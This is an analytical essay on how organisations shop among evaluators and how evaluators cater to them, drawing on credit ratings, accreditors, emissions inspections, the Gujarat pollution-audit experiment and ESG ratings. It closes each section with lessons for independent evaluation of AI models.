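An investor who knows how many opinions the issuer collected can subtract the expected bias but still loses information. The most favorable of three estimates, once corrected, has an error variance of 0.56σ², compared with 0.33σ² for the average of all three. If the agencies share much of their data and method, their errors will be correlated and the issuer will gain less from shopping. A correlation of 0.75 halves the biases listed above.

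Shopping for ratings lets an issuer get the grade it needs with a lower-quality security. With three independent ratings, the security can be 0.85σ below the standard and the highest rating will still meet the standard on average. Even purely random disagreement among raters therefore gives the issuer a reason to put less effort into quality.

### When agencies lower their standards

Agencies may also cater, meaning that they loosen their standards to win or keep business. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled an agency that privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad. The agency's information is correct with probability e, and a bad investment defaults with probability p. No issuer buys a bad rating, so an honest agency that sees bad news earns nothing. If it reports good news instead, it earns a fee f, but it loses its future profits R if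 the investment defaults and investors discover the lie. It inflates the rating when

f > e × p × R

Suppose the agency's information is right 90% of the time and 20% of bad investments default. A lie then costs the agency an expected 18% of its future profits, so a fee worth 10% of those profits is not worth lying for. In a boom, when only 10% of bad investments default, the expected cost drops to 9% and lying for the same fee becomes profitable.

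The more investors take ratings at face value, the more a good rating is worth to the issuer and the more the agency can charge for it. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and ignore an inflated rating. But even a sensible investor may trust ratings. For example, a pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on how the investments turn out has little reason to investigate.

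Competition has mixed effects on catering in this model. A second good rating adds less value than the first, so each of two agencies charges less and gains less by lying, but each also has less future profit to lose. Two agencies are worse than one in a broad range of cases because issuers can shop for ratings. If both agencies are honest and 90% accurate, a bad investment has a 19% chance of getting at least one good rating, compared with 10% from a single agency. This result depends on the issuer being free to hide the bad rating, so it isn't a reason to avoid having several evaluators who all publish their results.

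### What happened when Fitch grew

Moody's and S&P dominated the rating of company bonds until Fitch became a serious competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) measures competition by Fitch's market share. As Fitch's share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting default. The last two results matter most, because higher ratings alone could have meant that companies had become safer.

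But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, adjusted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels. It is therefore unsettled whether competition inflated company ratings. Coffee also argues that the agencies' failure was largely confined to structured products, so if company ratings deteriorated, the damage was much smaller.

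### Shopping or catering in structured debt

The strongest evidence of catering comes from CDOs. Griffin and colleagues collected 2,790 of them, issued between 1997 and 2007, with $1.8 trillion in AAA tranches. If agencies were honest and issuers only shopped for ratings, a deal with two AAA ratings should be safer than a deal with one, because the single rating suggests that another agency refused to give AAA. Investors seem to have believed this, since they accepted an interest rate about 0.04 percentage points lower on deals rated by both Moody's and S&P. That saved the issuer about $1.5 million on a typical deal, three times the usual fee for a rating.

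The deals with both ratings did worse. Deals that only one of the two agencies had rated had about 72% lower odds of a formal default event, or 63% lower after adjusting for the risk investors perceived at the time. Each deal's contract defines these events, so the agencies could not influence this measure by delaying downgrades.

Only 11% of the deals were rated by just one of Moody's and S&P, and those deals may have been unusual. Banks may also have sought two ratings for their most doubtful deals, or sold those deals to less sophisticated buyers. So Griffin and colleagues examined 716 deals for which they had both agencies' assumptions. The agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how strongly those defaults would be correlated differed by 57%. Yet in the full sample, among tranches that both agencies rated and at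 least one rated AAA, they gave the same rating to 96% by value.

The agencies reached this agreement by departing from their own models. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P typically approved 7% more than its own model supported. In the reverse case, Moody's approved 3.5% more than its model supported. An agency might have good reasons for such adjustments, such as a skilled manager whom the model ignores, but deals with larger upward adjustments were later downgraded further. S&P also later made larger downgrades to deals whose assets it had originally thought riskier than Moody's did. The original disagreement therefore contained information about risk, which the agencies removed from the published ratings.

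Matching verdicts are therefore weak evidence that evaluators really agree. Issuers may still be shopping for ratings, since agencies feel pressure to cater to an issuer only because it can take its business to another agency.

An earlier study by Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found the opposite. Agencies downgraded structured securities with one rating more often than those with several, as one would expect if issuers had shopped for ratings. Griffin and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to the studies' different samples. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied the securities inside 534 CDOs, rather than the tranches of the CDOs, and their data stopped in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Griffin's team followed ratings until June 2010 and found much the same results when they analyzed only CDOs built from asset-backed securities. Their study is the better evidence on AAA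 tranches of CDOs. Both studies could be right about the securities they examined, and Benmelech and Dlugosz doubted that shopping had caused the collapse, since most of their tranches had two or three ratings.

### What issuers optimized

The agencies published their methods, so a bank could estimate in advance how large an AAA tranche a pool would support. Bolton and colleagues discuss "rating at the edge", in which the bank makes the top tranche as large as it can without losing its AAA rating. In their model, this restructuring adds nothing for investors who understand the risk and only helps the bank sell more to those who trust the rating.

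Banks seem to have designed their deals around Moody's model more often than S&P's. In the 716 deals that Griffin and colleagues examined, the actual size of the AAA tranche differed on average by 6.5% from the size Moody's model produced and by 8.4% from the size S&P's model produced. Moody's viewed the assets more leniently in 63% of deals. This pattern would result if banks designed deals to fit Moody's model and expected S&P to follow. It resembles doing the minimum to satisfy the most lenient acceptable evaluator, except that the stricter evaluator also changed its position.

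The loans themselves got worse. Coffee reports that the share of subprime mortgages with little or no documentation rose from 28.5% in 2001 to 50.8% in 2006. The share that were interest-only rose from zero to 37.8% in 2005, then fell. The agencies did not adjust their ratings for either trend or verify the facts that went into their models. A study Coffee cites found that securitised loan portfolios were 20% more likely to default than similar portfolios that had not been securitised. Lenders had less reason to care about quality once someone else would bear the losses, so ratings were not the only cause, but stricter ratings would have made poor loans harder to sell.

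The banks that assembled CDOs added another layer of selection, because they had an incentive to look for securities with the highest return for a given rating. Those securities are often the ones rated too generously. Griffin and colleagues cite research showing that mortgage securities inside CDOs later performed worse than other mortgage securities. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it required no secret knowledge of the rating methods, because the banks only had to choose by price among securities with the same rating.

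### Counting the lowest or the middle rating

Regulators can choose a rule that makes shopping for ratings less profitable. For company bonds, they counted the lower rating if a bond had two and the middle one if it had three, according to ERIM's article *Dion Bongaerts publishes in the Journal of Finance*. The most important boundary is between investment grade and the riskier bonds below it, which many institutions are allowed to hold only in limited amounts or not at all.

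Suppose that S&P rates a bond just above the investment-grade boundary and Moody's rates it just below. With two ratings, the lower one counts, so the bond misses investment grade. The issuer can then ask Fitch for a third rating, and the middle of the three will count. The bond qualifies if Fitch sides with S&P and stays below investment grade if Fitch sides with Moody's. The middle of three ratings can never be below the lower of the first two, so the third rating carries no regulatory risk. It can't help if S&P and Moody's agree, because the middle rating will match theirs whatever Fitch decides.

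Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (*Tiebreaker*, 2009) studied why issuers bought this third opinion. Almost all the bonds in their sample, from 2002 to 2007, had ratings from Moody's and S&P, and 40% to 60% also had one from Fitch. Issuers might have wanted to give investors more information, to shop for a higher rating, or to get a better regulatory classification. Only the regulatory motive fitted the evidence, and Fitch's rating added little information about credit quality. Griffin and colleagues describe the same research as finding some shopping near the investment-grade boundary. The two descriptions differ partly in what they count as shopping, since an issuer that buys a rating in the hope of breaking a tie is shopping in a sense, even if it hides nothing.

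The table extends the earlier arithmetic to other rules. It shows how far the rating that counts will be from the truth, on average, if the agencies are honest and their errors are independent.

| Rule | 2 agencies | 3 agencies | 5 agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer publishes its best rating | +0.56σ | +0.85σ | +1.16σ |
| Issuer publishes its best two, and the lower counts | −0.56σ | 0 | +0.50σ |
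| All publish, and the middle counts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All publish, and the lowest counts | −0.56σ | −0.85σ | −1.16σ |

(With two agencies, the middle rating is the average of the two.) Requiring two ratings instead of one removes the expected bias if the issuer can choose from three agencies, but only a little over half of it if there are five. Counting the lowest of all the ratings overcorrects, because it penalizes sound issuers when one agency mistakenly rates them too low. Issuers also gain nothing under that rule by volunteering for an extra evaluation. None of these rules prevents catering, because if S&P has already moved to match Moody's, the lowest and highest ratings are the same.

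### Reforms since 2008, and raters whom investors pay

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three large rating agencies that issuers would pay them upfront, whatever the rating. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, upfront payment removes the agencies' incentive to inflate ratings but still lets issuers hide bad ones, so regulators would also have to require publication of every rating. Even then, an agency that gets paid regardless has less reason to invest in accuracy, so they also recommend oversight of the agencies' methods.

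Congress went further in 2010 and asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to create a system for assigning agencies to structured products. According to Bush, the commission never created one. The European Union let issuers keep choosing agencies but, from 2013, required at least two published ratings for each structured product. Agencies must also submit their ratings to a public platform, which makes suspicious agreement easier to spot.

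Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) tested the European rules on 12,469 tranches in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*. They could not observe hidden ratings, so they inferred investors' suspicions from the spread, the extra interest each tranche paid over a benchmark. From 1998 to 2007, spreads were about 19% lower on tranches with several ratings than on those with one. From 2014 to 2018, the gap was 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Before the crisis, spreads were also about 19% higher when agencies agreed, perhaps because investors suspected catering, and this premium disappeared too. Agencies gave matching ratings to about 85% of tranches during the boom and 75% under the new rules.

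Some signs of ratings shopping remained. Spreads were still about a quarter lower on tranches with three ratings than on tranches with two, so investors may have suspected that issuers with two ratings were hiding a third. Some issuers still published only one rating because national authorities enforce the rule unevenly.

These results are fragile. Karimov and colleagues acknowledge that the crisis itself could have made issuers and investors more careful, regardless of the new rules. When they compared matched tranches instead, they found no significant premium for agreement in either period, and so no clear premium that the reform could have removed. In the matched comparison, post-reform spreads were also 1.08 percentage points higher on tranches with several ratings than on tranches with one. So large a reversal is hard to believe, because the average spread in the whole sample was only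 1.29 points.

American evidence suggests that ratings shopping can become hidden. Owlett (2016), a student thesis, repeated the CDO study with post-crisis data. Deals with only one rating had become much more common, S&P and Moody's disagreed less often about AAA grades, and deals rated by both now had fewer downgrades than deals rated by one. Owlett infers that banks were sounding out agencies informally before asking for a rating. A rule requiring publication of every formal rating would not cover those conversations.

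A few agencies, such as Egan-Jones, have sold their ratings to investors instead. Research that Griffin and colleagues review found that these ratings were better than issuer-paid ones, and that competition from Egan-Jones improved S&P's ratings of corporate bonds, especially for companies that outsiders find hard to assess. If Becker and Milbourn are right about Fitch, adding an evaluator can have opposite effects depending on who pays, because issuers could take their business to Fitch, whereas investors could use Egan-Jones's ratings to notice when S&P was wrong.

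Investor-paid ratings remain rare because people can still copy them, and investors aren't impartial either. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* reprints the remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Coffee notes that many fund managers like inflated ratings, which let them hold risky bonds with high returns.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

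A developer can gain by shopping among evaluators whenever it can see several results and publish only one. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment on small open models, a model's rate of unsafe answers varied across scorers with a typical standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points. If those differences followed a bell curve, a developer that tried three such scorers and reported the lowest rate could expect to publish a figure about 13 points below the average. Evaluators of frontier models may disagree less, but nobody has measured by how much.

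AI evaluators could also face similar pressure to cater to developers. There are only a few frontier developers, as there were only a few large underwriters, so an evaluator that loses one loses a large share of the developers it could evaluate. Independent, grant-funded testers don't depend on a developer's fee, but they need its consent to test anything beyond the public product. Catering would be hard to detect. Griffin and colleagues could detect it only because they had each agency's original assumptions as well as its final rating, and outsiders rarely see an AI evaluator's provisional findings.

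Investors eventually learn which AAA securities defaulted, and this disciplines credit raters in a way that AI evaluators mostly escape. A dangerous flaw in an AI model may never cause a visible incident, or may cause one that nobody can trace to the property an evaluator passed. The p in the catering formula is therefore very low for AI evaluators, so reputation does less to keep them honest.

On the other hand, AI developers have less to gain from a lenient verdict than bond issuers did. An AAA rating determined which institutions could buy a bond and how much capital they had to hold against it, while few AI evaluations have any legal effect. A developer that expects a bad result can often skip the evaluation and report its own tests, which bond issuers couldn't do. It has less control over academic benchmarks, because anyone with customer access to its model can run them and publish the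 results. Rating agencies, by contrast, very rarely rate a security without being asked. If governments start to attach legal benefits to a private evaluator's approval, developers will have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient one.

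## Accreditors and auditors chosen by those they examine

Accreditation is usually pass or fail, so a college or hospital gets most of the benefit by just meeting the standard. Organisations that can choose their examiner often don't pick the easiest, and examiners that need clients often don't keep getting easier, though one might expect both. There is a good theoretical reason for this, but whether it applies depends on who relies on the pass and what they know about the examiner.

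American college and hospital accreditors write their own standards, so they can differ in what they measure and how they weigh it. Vehicle inspectors and the pollution auditors of Gujarat, a state in western India, each apply a single official standard and differ only in how honestly they enforce it. The evidence on inspectors and auditors is much stronger, but little of it bears on disagreement between metrics.

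### Why the easiest examiner is often no use

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes a sponsor who wants users to adopt an idea, such as a new technical standard. The sponsor picks a certifier, who studies the idea and approves or rejects it, and users then decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give to the sponsor's interests relative to the users', and users know this.

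A friendly certifier approves some ideas that are bad for users, so its approval does less to persuade them. That weaker approval is enough for a sponsor whose idea already looks good, but a sponsor whose idea looks doubtful needs stronger evidence and has to go to a strict certifier to get it.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a product's value to users is its reputation, which everyone knows, plus a hidden part that only the certifier sees. The hidden part is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. Users adopt a certified product if products with that reputation and certificate are worth at least zero on average.

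| Reputation | Lowest pass mark that still persuades users | Chance of passing at that mark | Chance of passing at a mark of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.8 | 80% | 40% |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| −0.8 | −0.2 | 20% | 10% |

Suppose the product with the worst reputation were submitted to the certifier with a pass mark of −0.8. It would pass half the time, but products like it that passed would be worth −0.3 on average, so nobody would adopt it. The main argument against a general race to the bottom is that leniency is least useful to the candidates that most need it.

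The lenient certifier still harms some users. In every row of the table, the sponsor sets the pass mark so low that users gain nothing on average, and half of the certified products are worth less than zero.

Sponsors can also offer users concessions, such as cheaper licences. In the example, a concession worth 0.3 would raise the weakest product's chance of a persuasive pass from 20% to 50%. For an AI developer with a poor reputation, the equivalent might be a safety improvement that outsiders can check for themselves.

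Some evidence supports the theory. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, found that better technical standards tended to come from organisations friendlier to sponsors, and that those organisations demanded fewer concessions. This is a favourable case for the theory, because the users of technical standards are mostly companies that know the organisations well.

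Lerner and Tirole also conclude that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a standard is only mildly attractive. That conclusion is hard to apply to AI safety because many of the people an unsafe model could harm, such as the victims of a cyberattack, never decided to use it and had no say in which certificate was good enough.

The argument also fails if a law or a large buyer treats all certificates alike. All three products in the example would then go to the certifier with the lowest mark. A government would create this situation if it licensed private AI evaluators and accepted a pass from any of them.

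Even without such a rule, competition can weaken the better examiners. *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market* (Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2013) models an accurate, expensive auditor competing with a cheaper, less accurate one for companies that all need an audit. If auditors have some freedom in what they report, competition pushes the accurate one to behave more like its rival. In this model, fining companies for false statements helps, but fining auditors for mistakes doesn't, because they pass the cost on to every client, honest or not.

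### American colleges

A US college needs a recognised accreditor's approval to take part in federal student grant and loan programs, which provide more than $100 billion a year, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026). Any recognised accreditor will do, so a weak college can choose a lenient one without losing any of this money.

Until recently, most colleges had little choice of accreditor. *The U.S. Department of Education's Proposal on Accreditation* (2026), by the college association ACE, explains that federal rules had required accreditors to cover a region of at least three nearby states. The government stopped recognising accreditors by region in July 2020.

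Some states have since pushed their colleges to change accreditors. According to AAUP's *What is accreditation?*, Florida's SB 7044 requires state colleges to use a different accreditor in each cycle. AAUP, a professors' association, opposes the law and calls it political retaliation. McLean (2026), in *State lawmakers eye accreditation policy changes as new agency forms*, reports that a growing number of Republican-controlled states have proposed letting public colleges leave their accreditors for a new one, the Commission for Public Higher Education.

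Florida's governor announced the new commission in 2025. Florida and the Trump administration finance it, and state university systems appoint most of the people who oversee it, so the organisations it examines help run it. It approved its first college, Florida Polytechnic University, in October 2026 (Blake (2026), in *Aspiring Accreditor Approves First Institution*). At least ten colleges have said they intend to apply, all of them members of the South's established accreditor, the Commission on Colleges and Universities. They are keeping their existing accreditation at least until the new commission wins federal recognition.

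Other accreditors are also trying to enter the field. Five independent colleges have signed up with the National Association for Academic Excellence, according to Knott's *5 Colleges Sign On as Founding Members of New Accreditor* (2026). The Postsecondary Commission, which presents itself as an accreditor for colleges focused on outcomes, has applied for federal recognition. The government called for public comments in June, according to PolicyRisk's *Education Department Reviews New Postsecondary Accreditor* (2026).

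The government wants this competition. Its final regulations, issued in October 2026 and effective in July 2027, make it easier for new accreditors to enter, according to *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (Spitalniak, 2026). A new accreditor no longer has to operate for two years before it applies for recognition. It can instead qualify by, for example, establishing standards and procedures and receiving at least one application. Dozens of higher education groups had argued that the rules could lower the standard for new accreditors, according to *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight* (Blake, 2026). The Education Department's chief higher education official replied that existing accreditors had behaved as a cartel.

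The department's August draft, which it finalised without substantive changes, also makes it easier for colleges to switch accreditors. A college must show reasonable cause, but the department will accept its reasons unless it finds that the college wants to evade the law, avoid oversight, obtain aid by deception or otherwise undermine the aid programmes. A college may also hold two accreditations at once and choose which one counts for federal aid. Being on probation with one accreditor, or losing its approval, does not by itself make a request for a second one unreasonable. This comes close to a rule that counts the better of two results, under which a second evaluator added nothing in the earlier four-property example.

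No good study has measured what happens to colleges that change accreditor. The U.S. Department of Education calls the causal evidence "limited", because few colleges switch and those that do may differ from the rest. It counts only ten voluntary departures since 2020 from the seven accreditors that used to be regional, and fewer than 50 ever. The count includes only colleges still open in 2026, so it would miss any college that moved to a more lenient accreditor and then closed, which is the kind of case a critic would most want to see.

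The department argues that competition won't cause a "race to the bottom", because every accreditor must still meet the federal criteria. It also cites theoretical work in which competing certifiers reveal more than a monopolist does. But its 2019 budget estimate allowed for the possibility that strong colleges would expand and that colleges with poor results would find more lenient accreditors.

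The federal criteria allow accreditors to set low standards. The department found that one accreditor, the Higher Learning Commission, approves colleges with near-perfect graduation rates and others with rates well below 20%. Third Way's *So You Want to Be an Accreditor* counts 116 accredited colleges that graduated less than a quarter of their bachelor's students in 2022–23 and together took in more than $4 billion in financial aid. These standards developed when colleges had little choice of accreditor, so competition can't explain much of their weakness, and an examiner without competitors can also set a low standard.

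Choice can affect accreditors even when members rarely switch, since an accreditor may change its standards to keep members from leaving. The department expects the threat of competition to improve accreditors in this way, but it could also make them more lenient.

The southern accreditor, which competes with the new commission, rewrote its standards in December 2026. It dropped a requirement for full-time faculty in every programme and removed language giving faculty authority over the curriculum, as Moody (2026) reports in *The Commission Approves New Standards*. It also added a duty to promote intellectual diversity. Its president denies that the new standard is lighter. The accreditor also had a new leader and new federal guidance to follow, so it is hard to say how much competition influenced the changes. Whether the standard is now lower also depends on which requirements one thinks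 matter. The same is true when comparing two AI safety evaluators that weight different properties.

### Hospitals

Hospitals are a better place to compare accreditors, because several accreditors have operated side by side for years and researchers can track patient outcomes. To take part in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, a hospital needs either approval from a recognised private accreditor or a review by a state agency. The Joint Commission is the largest accreditor. Its competitors set their own standards, but every accreditor's standards must meet Medicare's minimum.

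In 2018, Lam and colleagues at Harvard compared 4,400 hospitals. The Joint Commission had accredited 2,847 of them, other private bodies had accredited 490, and state agencies had reviewed the rest. The Joint Commission's hospitals had no better results than those with other accreditors, according to Commins in *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers*. Crist reports that the researchers found no difference between these two groups in deaths, readmissions or patients' experience. Accredited hospitals as a group had a slightly lower readmission rate for medical conditions than state-reviewed ones, at 22.4% against 23.2%.

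Letting hospitals choose their accreditor does not seem to have produced a group of hospitals with visibly worse results. That could be because Medicare's minimum keeps every accreditor's standards high enough, or because accreditation has little effect on these results. Because hospitals chose their accreditors, a better accreditor could also look average if it had more difficult hospitals.

Pellegrini (2019) objects that studies should examine the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve, and cites a review in which 135 of 170 statistical studies favoured accreditation or certification. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker because researchers are more likely to publish positive results and most of these studies presumably did not compare one accreditor with another.

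A later study, *Association between hospital accrediting agencies and hospital outcomes of care*, did make that comparison. It found that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had different death rates from chronic lung disease than those accredited by DNV, a competitor, and different death rates from heart failure than those accredited by HFAP, another competitor. But the researchers compared several outcomes across several pairs of accreditors, so these two differences could be due to chance.

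Medicare's administrators have issued new rules that tighten checks on accreditors' work and limit the consulting that accreditors can sell, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Issues Final Rule to Strengthen Oversight of Health Care Accrediting Organizations*. An accreditor that advises a hospital on how to pass has an interest in seeing it pass.

### Vehicle inspections

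Many American states require regular emissions tests and let drivers choose a private garage to do them. The legal limits are the same throughout the state, and certificates from all licensed garages are equally valid. A driver whose car pollutes heavily therefore has an incentive to look for a lenient garage.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) used 28 million vehicle tests from more than 11,000 facilities to study whether competition makes garages more lenient. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

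Garages don't open in random places, and areas with many garages may have cleaner cars. The loss of customers is harder to explain by cleaner cars, because drivers were avoiding the garages that had failed their cars. Limits on what garages can charge may make them more lenient, since a garage that can't offer a lower price can still offer an easier test.

In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied the effects of a state tightening its emissions limits for cars. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. The number of results also dropped sharply just past the limit, although a smooth spread would be expected if inspectors recorded what they measured.

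Scores could therefore cluster just inside a pass mark because the developer did only enough safety work to pass, or because the evaluator slightly altered failing results so that they passed. Telling the two apart requires an independent measurement.

### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers in Gujarat had that measurement and used it to study what happens when firms lose control of their auditors. The state requires certain polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that reports a violation risks losing the client.

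In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe running a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system, while the others kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
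- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, whatever the audit found.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors' reported readings bunched just below the legal limit, while the true readings were typically higher. For particulates, the auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, when the real share was 59%. They therefore reported most of the plants that exceeded the limit as compliant.

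Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

A separate survey at the end of the experiment found that plants under the new system had also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The largest cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which also faced the most serious penalties from the regulator.

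This is the best available causal evidence that how firms get their evaluators affects what the firms actually do. The plants under the new system were chosen at random, so they were not simply cleaner or more cooperative to begin with. Independent staff measured the emissions, so more generous audits cannot explain the improvement.

Every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks, so the experiment measured their combined effect but not the effect of each. More than one of these changes could have made lying unprofitable, as in the model of catering by credit raters. Random assignment and central payment remove most of the reward for lying, and back-checks make exposure much more likely. A regulator that copied only the central fund could therefore not count on the same result. The bonus for accuracy began a year later, but comparing the two years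 would mix its effect with anything else that changed.

All the auditors measured the same pollutants against the same limits, so the experiment does not show how firms respond when honest evaluators use different metrics. It also relied on measurements that a second team could repeat. This is harder in AI safety, where two honest evaluators can judge the same answers and report very different rates of unsafe behaviour. To detect a false report, a back-check on an AI evaluator would have to use the same model version, harness and scorer, so it would confirm an honestly reported result even if the metric was bad.

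The plants also faced a regulator that could punish them. Truthful audits gave the regulator better information about which plants to punish, and the plants most exposed to punishment made the largest cuts. Most AI evaluators have no such regulator to act on their findings.

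## Public ratings that companies do not choose

Several agencies rate thousands of listed companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, which covers issues from toxic waste to board composition. The agencies usually rate companies without being asked, sell the results to investors, and disagree widely with one another. Because a company can't drop a harsh rater, ESG ratings are more useful than credit ratings for studying the effects of disagreement when companies can't choose their raters.

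Raters are not completely separate from the companies they rate. *Who should pay for ESG ratings?* (Lovo and Olivier, 2024) cites a 2022 survey by the EU's markets regulator in which investors paid for two-thirds of ESG ratings, so the rest must be paid for in other ways. Some raters also do business with the companies they rate. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) cites research in which ESG raters owned by credit rating agencies favoured companies that were already paying the parent for credit ratings.

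### Where the disagreement comes from

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, while credit ratings correlate at 0.99. If ESG scores follow a bell curve, a company in one rater's top tenth has about a 35% chance of being in another's.

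The raters divide ESG conduct into incompatible sets of indicators, 709 in all. To compare the raters, the researchers sorted the indicators into 64 categories, such as water or labour practices, and averaged each rater's indicators within each category. They then estimated how much weight each rater gives each category by finding the weights that best reproduced its published ratings. The ratings reconstructed from these weights explained 79% to 99% of the variation in the published ones.

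For any company, the difference between two ratings can then be split up:

difference = scope + measurement + weight

Scope is the part of the difference between two raters' scores that comes from categories only one of them covers. Measurement is the difference that remains in the shared categories when both raters' scores get the same weights, and weight is the remainder.

In a hypothetical example, rater A gives a company +1.0 for labour practices and −1.0 for lobbying, where zero is average. It weights labour at 0.6 and lobbying at 0.4, for a rating of 0.20. Rater B ignores lobbying, gives labour practices only +0.2 and weights them at 0.8, for a rating of 0.16. The ratings differ by just 0.04, although the raters disagree sharply about how the company treats its workers. With a common weight of 0.7 on labour, measurement contributes 0.56 to the difference, scope −0.40 and weight −0.12.

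Across all pairs of raters, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. An alternative calculation made measurement and scope about equally important. Weight played a minor role in both calculations, so raters could agree on what matters most and still give very different ratings.

Some of the measurement disagreement looks like error. Raters' scores on whether a company's chair is also its chief executive had a correlation of only 0.59, even though this is a matter of public record. Some of the disagreement reflects each rater's general opinion of a company. A company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with that rater in others, possibly because analysts specialise in companies rather than topics, so a good impression carries over. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores.

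Raters also grade the same company against different peer groups. Refinitiv classes British American Tobacco as a food and beverage company, while MSCI classes it as a tobacco company. To measure the effect of such choices, Kim and colleagues simulated scores from raw figures that Refinitiv and S&P both hold. When they minimized measurement differences, peer groups explained about 30% of the raters' disagreement over whole industries, almost eight times as much as measurement did. That leaves about two-thirds, which must have come from how each rater turns a figure into a score. When measurement differed more, peer groups mattered about half as much as measurement. The effect on individual companies is much smaller. In the real ratings, differences in how raters treated industries accounted for under 5% of the variation in company scores.

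### More disclosure, more disagreement

Three large raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more about their ESG conduct, according to *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019 working paper, published in 2022), which covers ratings of 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016. Disagreement also grew after a country or stock exchange made disclosure compulsory, relative to companies elsewhere. This makes it less likely that the pattern is explained by some hidden trait of companies that choose to disclose more.

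Their explanation is that raters treat missing data in similar ways. If a company doesn't report workplace injuries, each rater fills the gap with a rule of thumb, such as assuming the worst or using the industry average. Once the company publishes its injury rate, each rater must judge whether the rate is good. If so, the earlier agreement came partly from similar guesses, and losing it need not mean that investors know less.

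Christensen and colleagues found the effect mainly in environmental and social ratings, and suggest that people agree more about what good governance is. This is hard to reconcile with another study's results. *Aggregate Confusion* found that raters agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.53 for the environment. Raters might share a broad idea of good governance but still measure it badly.

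Cheng, Lou and Yang (2023) found in *ESG Reporting Divergence* that raters disagreed more about American companies whose ESG reports differed more from other companies' reports. Disclosure in a common format might therefore affect rating disagreement differently from disclosure in general.

Raters may also hide disagreement, even when investors pay them. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) describes research that rebuilt MSCI's scores from its published rules and compared them with the scores it issued from 2014 to 2022. MSCI's review committees made larger adjustments when a rating would otherwise have differed from a competitor's. Credit raters did something similar with CDOs, but under pressure from issuers. The researchers think MSCI's clients may prefer stable ratings because a rating change can force a fund to trade.

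The study also found that the adjustments left scores bunched just short of the thresholds where a company's letter grade would change. MSCI replies that its current scores show no systematic bunching and that it changed its method to address past patterns. MSCI's evidence dates from April 2026, so it doesn't contradict the study, which covers earlier years.

### What companies did about their ratings

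The most encouraging evidence comes from *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010), which studied environmental ratings by KLD, an early ESG rater. Companies with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none, according to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*. The emissions data came from reports that American plants must file with the government, so a company could not produce this result just by impressing KLD. Heavy polluters may have had the cheapest cuts available and might have made some of them anyway. But the comparison with unrated companies makes that explanation less likely, as does KLD's decision to widen its coverage for its own reasons. Later research by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley found larger cuts where more of a rated company's peers were also rated.

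A good rating can lead a company to behave worse. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) reports that companies that KLD rated favourably in the early 1990s performed worse afterwards. Some managers may have relaxed once they had the rating. Others may have worried that shareholders would see a reputation for virtue as a sign of wasted money.

More recent evidence on environmental practices is less encouraging. In *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings*, Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2023) followed 3,665 American companies through 4,679 changes in their MSCI ratings. After a downgrade, companies improved their governance but not their environmental or social practices. After an upgrade, their governance got worse. The researchers suspect that governance is cheapest to fix and that managers stop attending to it once they have the grade they wanted, which would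 both be forms of minimum compliance.

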